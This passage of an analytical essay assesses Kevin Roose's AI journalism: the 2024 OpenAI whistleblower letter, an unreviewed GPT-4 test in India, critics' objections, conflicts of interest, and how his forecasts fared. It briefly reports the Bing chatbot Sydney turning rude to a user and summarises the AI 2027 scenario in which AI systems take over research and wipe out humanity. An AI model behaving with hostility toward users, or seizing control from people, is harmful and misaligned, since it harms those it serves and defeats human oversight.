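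The signatories argued that governments had little oversight of the labs, which left employees among the few people able to hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks from AI were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned.
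2. They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. They would let staff raise concerns in public as well, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts and his equity

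Kokotajlo, then 31, had joined OpenAI in 2022, and part of his job was to forecast AI progress. He told Roose that he estimated a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027, whereas in his previous job he had predicted that it might arrive in 2050. He put his p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, at 70 percent.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more effort into guarding against risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

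OpenAI's standard exit papers included a nondisparagement agreement, and anyone who refused to sign it risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He said his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose it all. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his forecasts, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

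Vox had broken the story of the agreements in May, and Roose credited it. Hilton then said, in an account quoted by Fortune (2024), that he had signed when he left purely to keep his equity, and that the terms forbade him even to disclose that the agreement existed. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to drop the clause and release former employees from it.

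OpenAI's answer to Roose was much less specific. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also mentioned an anonymous integrity hotline for staff.

### The test in India

Kokotajlo made one allegation that outsiders could check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before release. Microsoft has described setting up its processes in 2021, "well ahead of regulation". Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that the safety board never approved the test. He said that when the board learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, it did nothing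 to stop a wider release.

Roose made clear that this account was second-hand. He also reported that Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Shaw's denial was consistent with Microsoft's statement to Semafor in February 2023 that the chat feature it tested in India was "based on earlier models".

Microsoft later reversed itself. In a second statement, included in the updated article that the blogger JL (2024) reposted, Shaw said the company had done more research and found that a small Bing test did use an early form of GPT-4. He also acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the test in advance, but had approved it later.

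Microsoft reversed its position within weeks. JL's post dates from June 2024, and a copy saved on 27 July already includes the confirmation. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says Microsoft admitted the test only after The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, a date almost two years too late.

Shaw confirmed the main facts, that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 and had skipped the review. His statement did not settle what the safety board did when it found out. Hilton has since supported Kokotajlo on that point, telling The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

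The confirmation is also relevant to Roose's Bing column. In November 2022, a user in India complained about a hostile chatbot called Sydney, which he said became rude after he compared it to a robot named Sofia, according to Fortune (2023). His complaint may have come from the unreviewed test of GPT-4. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that he was talking to that version.

TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, summarising a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reports that an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam identifies the director as McCauley, but also says that OpenAI's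 leaders did not hear about the deployment at the time, which would partly excuse Altman's silence. The best-supported claim in the June 2024 story was therefore also part of the explanation missing from Roose's column on the firing.

### Did the whistleblowers say enough?

On the day the letter came out, Newton complained in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the group had given very few details. He wrote that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and noted that Microsoft denied it. He also thought that people who signed such letters failed to connect their fears to actual products and decisions, and said surprisingly little about what safe development would involve.

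Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the vagueness, and he thought employees should be free to speak. Since Microsoft's reversal, his best example of a thin accusation no longer holds. The rest of his objection is a fair criticism of the article, which contains many expressions of alarm but reports only one unsafe release. It is less fair to the letter, whose signatories were still asking for permission to give details.

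### What followed

OpenAI's promise to drop the nondisparagement clause met part of the letter's first demand, though the pressure to do so came mainly from Vox's reporting. The results on safety work were mixed. Late in 2024 the company told Rosie Campbell that it was dissolving her AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She left, and testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work. Under questioning, she said that in her speculative opinion OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. OpenAI still publishes evaluations of its models, and in February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic.

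California adopted some of the letter's ideas in SB 53, a law the governor signed in September 2025. It bars AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection is narrower than the letter proposed because it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks.

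In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. In one of its two endings, the AI systems wipe out humanity. That November, Kokotajlo said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate for AGI was around 2030. He said this before the rapid advances of 2026, and the 2027 date he gave Roose has not yet passed.

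## Was the coverage too close to the companies?

Roose had better access to the heads of the AI labs than almost any other reporter. That raises the suspicion of access journalism, in which a reporter who depends on a subject's cooperation may be less critical to keep it. His critics accused him of repeating company claims without testing them, and of helping the industry raise money by adopting its favourite term, AGI. His co-host and his newspaper also each had a conflict of interest.

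### Claims he did not test

In a New York Times article published on 27 February 2025, Roose described building apps by telling an AI model in plain language what he wanted. He said he had never written a line of code. One of his apps, LunchBox Buddy, suggested a lunch based on a photo of the fridge. He called the experience "mind-blowing" and compared it to using ChatGPT for the first time.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked the article that March in *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork’s Kevin Roose*. His best objection was that LunchBox Buddy was a poor test. Programmers had already published code that turns photos of fridges into recipes, so the models had presumably trained on it. The app might show that a model could reproduce familiar software, but not that it could write anything new.

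Marcus also argued that the last 20 percent of a job is much harder for AI than the first 80, as decades of work on driverless cars had shown. Debugging code is often harder than writing it, and someone who can't program will struggle to fix what the model gets wrong. Bugs hardly matter in a lunch app, but a faulty tool for writing emails could do serious harm. Roose acknowledged that the tools were buggy, but Marcus thought any expert would have told him how much he was underestimating the problem. Marcus inferred that the Times had not made Roose ask one. He said the piece read like "marketing for AI companies, even though it is framed as reporting".

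Marcus made much the same complaint about Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), a 67-minute episode released the next day. Amodei discussed a new Claude model, the race with China and his hopes and fears for AI. Marcus wrote that the hosts "essentially accept everything Amodei says without questioning" and found it hard to imagine a friendlier interview.

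Both pieces belong to genres that critics of technology journalism already distrusted. In *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine* (May 2024), Loewinger interviewed Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter who had studied press coverage of Uber and similar companies. Harnett's list of bad habits included uncritical interviews with founders and first-person product reviews. He thought even a critical review gives a company free advertising by presenting its product as something totally new.

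The podcaster Paris Marx, on the same programme, cited Roose's Bing column and said Roose had attributed thoughts and feelings to the chatbot. That criticism is unfair, because Roose wrote in the column that the chatbot was not sentient and explained how a language model could produce such replies. "Free advertising" is also an odd description of the column, since Microsoft restricted the chatbot after it was published.

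### The word AGI

Technology critic Max Read's objection would apply even if everything Roose wrote were true. In CJR's *Q&A* (April 2025), he argued that nobody can establish that AGI has arrived, because it has no accepted, measurable definition. The impression that it is close still helps companies raise money. Read said that journalists who announce that AGI is coming "become part of the industry", and he wanted them to keep some distance from the industry's way of talking.

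His example was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. In *The AI backlash backlash*, Read had already quoted a report by The Information that the two companies defined AGI as systems that could earn OpenAI's early investors the maximum profit they were due, about $100 billion. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also discussed this definition in *The AGI Mythology*. It cited Roose's March 2025 column in a passage on how AI firms promise that big advances are "just around the corner".

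Read also objected that the word compresses a gradual process into a single moment, which leaves the public waiting anxiously for a deadline instead of looking at how employers and governments already use AI.

Read's argument about money is the weaker part of his case. He showed who stood to gain from talk of AGI, but not that a newspaper column had ever influenced an investor. Under the contract, OpenAI's board would decide when to declare AGI, regardless of what the Times printed.

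His point about the vagueness was stronger. A commentary in The Straits Times set out what prominent people seemed to mean by AGI. Roose and Klein seemed to mean AI that could do almost any individual mental task as well as a person, though it might still be quite specialised. Altman and Amodei meant AI capable of work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and Hassabis meant a system that thinks like a human in every respect. So Roose had not simply copied the lab chiefs' definition, but readers who saw them all use the same word could easily assume they agreed.

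### Newton's partner and the Times's lawsuit

Neither conflict of interest was Roose's own. In January 2025 Newton's boyfriend became a software engineer at Anthropic. Newton wrote in Platformer's *Ethics policy* that his boyfriend had found the job independently, and that Anthropic did not know about the relationship when his boyfriend applied. Newton said his boyfriend would not be a source or tell him confidential information. They live together and share household expenses, but otherwise keep their finances separate.

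Newton links to this statement at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. Marcus mentions that, around the time of the Amodei interview, Newton gave an assurance that there was no conflict of interest. According to a copy of his Wikipedia entry, Newton announced on the podcast Hard Fork in February 2026 that he was engaged and that his fiancé worked for Anthropic.

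Few journalists disclose as much as Newton does, but disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and he was wrong if he thought he had none. He interviewed Anthropic's chief executive only weeks after his partner started work there. He also doesn't mention in his disclosure policy, last updated in February 2026, whether his fiancé owns Anthropic shares, which matters more now that the public can trade them. The conflict also involves Roose more directly than before, because he and Newton now own a company together. But it can't have affected the work that made Roose's name, because the Anthropic profile, the board coverage and the story about OpenAI's dissenters all came out before January 2025.

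The Times's conflict might push coverage the other way. In December 2023 the paper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, accusing OpenAI of copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the judge had still not ruled on that defence at the start of November 2026. A few days earlier OpenAI had accused the Times of pursuing "an undeserved payday".

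At a live Hard Fork show in June 2025, Altman walked on stage early and raised the lawsuit himself, asking whether the hosts would discuss "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He was referring to the Times's request that OpenAI preserve ChatGPT users' logs as evidence. The hosts replied that they had no knowledge of the paper's legal strategy and no influence over it, and they declined to give their own opinions. But PC Gamer's *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit* reported a retort from the stage that it must be hard when someone uses your data in ways you don't want, which seems to express an opinion. Newton's account of the evening, Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, discloses both the lawsuit and his boyfriend's job.

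Both conflicts of interest favour Anthropic. The lawsuit gives people at the Times a reason to be hard on OpenAI, and Newton's relationship gives him a reason to be kind to its main rival. The friendly Amodei interview and the tense Altman one fit that pattern, but Altman started the argument, and two interviews are too few to establish a bias. Roose's book excerpt about the feud between the two men is a better test of bias, and it includes much that is unflattering to Amodei, including his former colleagues' complaints about his moralising.

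### Roose's answer

Roose made his case in his column of 14 March 2025, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready.* He wrote that the change under way in AI was "bigger than most people understand", and he counted journalists among those people. If he was right, a reporter who kept a sceptical distance would also mislead readers.

Read told CJR he didn't think journalists were underestimating AI. He said the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were all believers, and that the Times had been "a huge driver" of the latest hype. He suspected Roose saw scepticism everywhere because so many people attacked him online. Roose had complained on social media of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously".

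He later wrote on the social network Bluesky that nobody could be a serious critic of AI while "in denial about how useful it is". That provoked the harshest attack on him, Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*. It argues that Roose sincerely believes life is about picking winners, and so sides with the rich and powerful men he expects to come out on top, first in cryptocurrency and then in AI. This is a guess about his character, and it does not fit his record well, since he reported on OpenAI's dissenters in 2024, after Altman had already won the power struggle there.

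Hard Fork also gave its critics at least a brief hearing. One of them recounts in *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against* that a producer asked him for a short critique for a segment in which the hosts would answer such complaints. He had previously urged the hosts to invite more critics of AI. Roose joked that he would do it if he could give the man a cattle brand reading "FEEL THE AGI".

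In his farewell letter, Roose promised to try to follow the advice of Floyd Norris, a columnist who had encouraged him at the start of his career. Norris told him that a reporter earns respect from the people he covers "not by being a cheerleader but by being accurate", and by being fair even to those he criticises. Roose also joked about using Claude as his career adviser. Critics who think he is too close to Anthropic will probably dislike the joke, but both it and the promise are weak evidence about his reporting.

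### Was he right about AI's progress?

Roose's optimism about AI does not prove that he had lost his independence from the companies, though critics often treat it as proof. A reporter can reach a wrong conclusion independently, or a right one by believing what executives told him.

Roose was much closer to the truth about coding than Marcus was. Marcus expected errors in AI-written code to persist "for decades" and could not imagine people without programming skills getting these tools to work well enough for serious use, except in very narrow cases. Less than two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. Much of that work is new and complicated, so it is much stronger evidence against the objection about copying than a lunch app is.

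Roose also built a much more ambitious tool than the lunch app. In January 2026, according to The Applied AI Observer, he spent about two hours building a replacement for Pocket, a discontinued app for saving articles to read later. His version had a browser extension and a mobile app, and Claude took five minutes to add a feature that reads articles aloud. Replacing a familiar product doesn't show originality either, but the result is hard to reconcile with Marcus's low expectations of non-programmers. Roose had not promised non-programmers commercial products anyway. The blog post *What Kevin Roose Missed About Vibecoding* describes the tools in his 2025 article as "software for one", mostly small apps for his own use.

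Marcus's warning about maintenance has held up better. The labs employ engineers who can catch a model's mistakes, but most of Roose's readers couldn't catch them on their own. It is too early to judge Marcus's prediction that large projects will need expert software architects for another decade or two.

Read's record is mixed too. He accepted in March 2025 that AI had become more reliable and more useful, and he used it to transcribe audio. But he also wrote that there was growing evidence of progress slowing, and advances since then have proved him wrong. Roose's claims about AGI are harder to judge because the term has no agreed definition. One person can claim that it has arrived and another that it is years away, which was Read's complaint about the word.

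Being right about coding doesn't show that Roose was independent. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within six months, so a reporter who simply believed him would also have been right about the direction.

### Was he independent of his sources?

A better test of independence is where Roose got his material and how much of it he could check.

| Piece | Main source | What he could check himself |
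|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | His own conversation | Every reply, in a transcript he published |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Executives and staff, at the company's invitation | What he saw in the office, and how Claude answered him |
| OpenAI's dissenters, June 2024 | Current and former employees | The open letter, but not the secret test in India |
| Coding with AI, February 2025 | His own apps | Whether they worked for him |
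| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Very little, because the model was not public |
| Altman and Amodei, September 2026 | Interviews, emails and chat records | What people had written at the time |

Readers could most easily check Roose's own experiments, because they could read the Bing transcript and the Times let them try a version of the lunch app. But one person's experiment shows little about how safe or reliable a model is for everyone else. Roose depended on the companies for that information, and he usually made this clear. In the Anthropic profile, for example, he admitted that he did not know whether the company's training method worked. Attributing a claim to a company keeps a report accurate, but the claim still reaches a large audience.

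Although Anthropic invited Roose to report on it, his profile wasn't flattering, since it included the argument that the company should stop building advanced models. But the invitation did limit what he could find out. He saw the employees' anxiety, but not the quarrels behind the company's founding, which he reported three years later using private emails.

The June 2024 story is the best evidence of Roose's independence. It embarrassed OpenAI, and Microsoft denied its most specific allegation before confirming the main facts. A reporter who put access first would have had good reason not to pursue it. Roose kept his access anyway, and Altman returned to Hard Fork a year later.

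Dissenters have aims too. Kokotajlo quit in protest and "wanted to sound the alarm", as Joshua Rothman wrote in The New Yorker. The open letter he helped organise came out on the same day as Roose's article, so the coverage also helped a campaign. That campaign gave the group a reason to choose its most alarming material. Roose helped readers allow for this by reporting what the group wanted and disclosing some members' ties to effective altruism.

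Forecasts were a harder problem for Roose because the dissenters and the executives largely agreed that AGI was near. Comparing what the two groups said could reveal whether a lab was behaving responsibly, but it couldn't test the belief they shared. Roose needed sceptics from outside the labs to do that. Marcus was right to want more of them in Roose's work, even though his own forecast about coding turned out to be the worse one.
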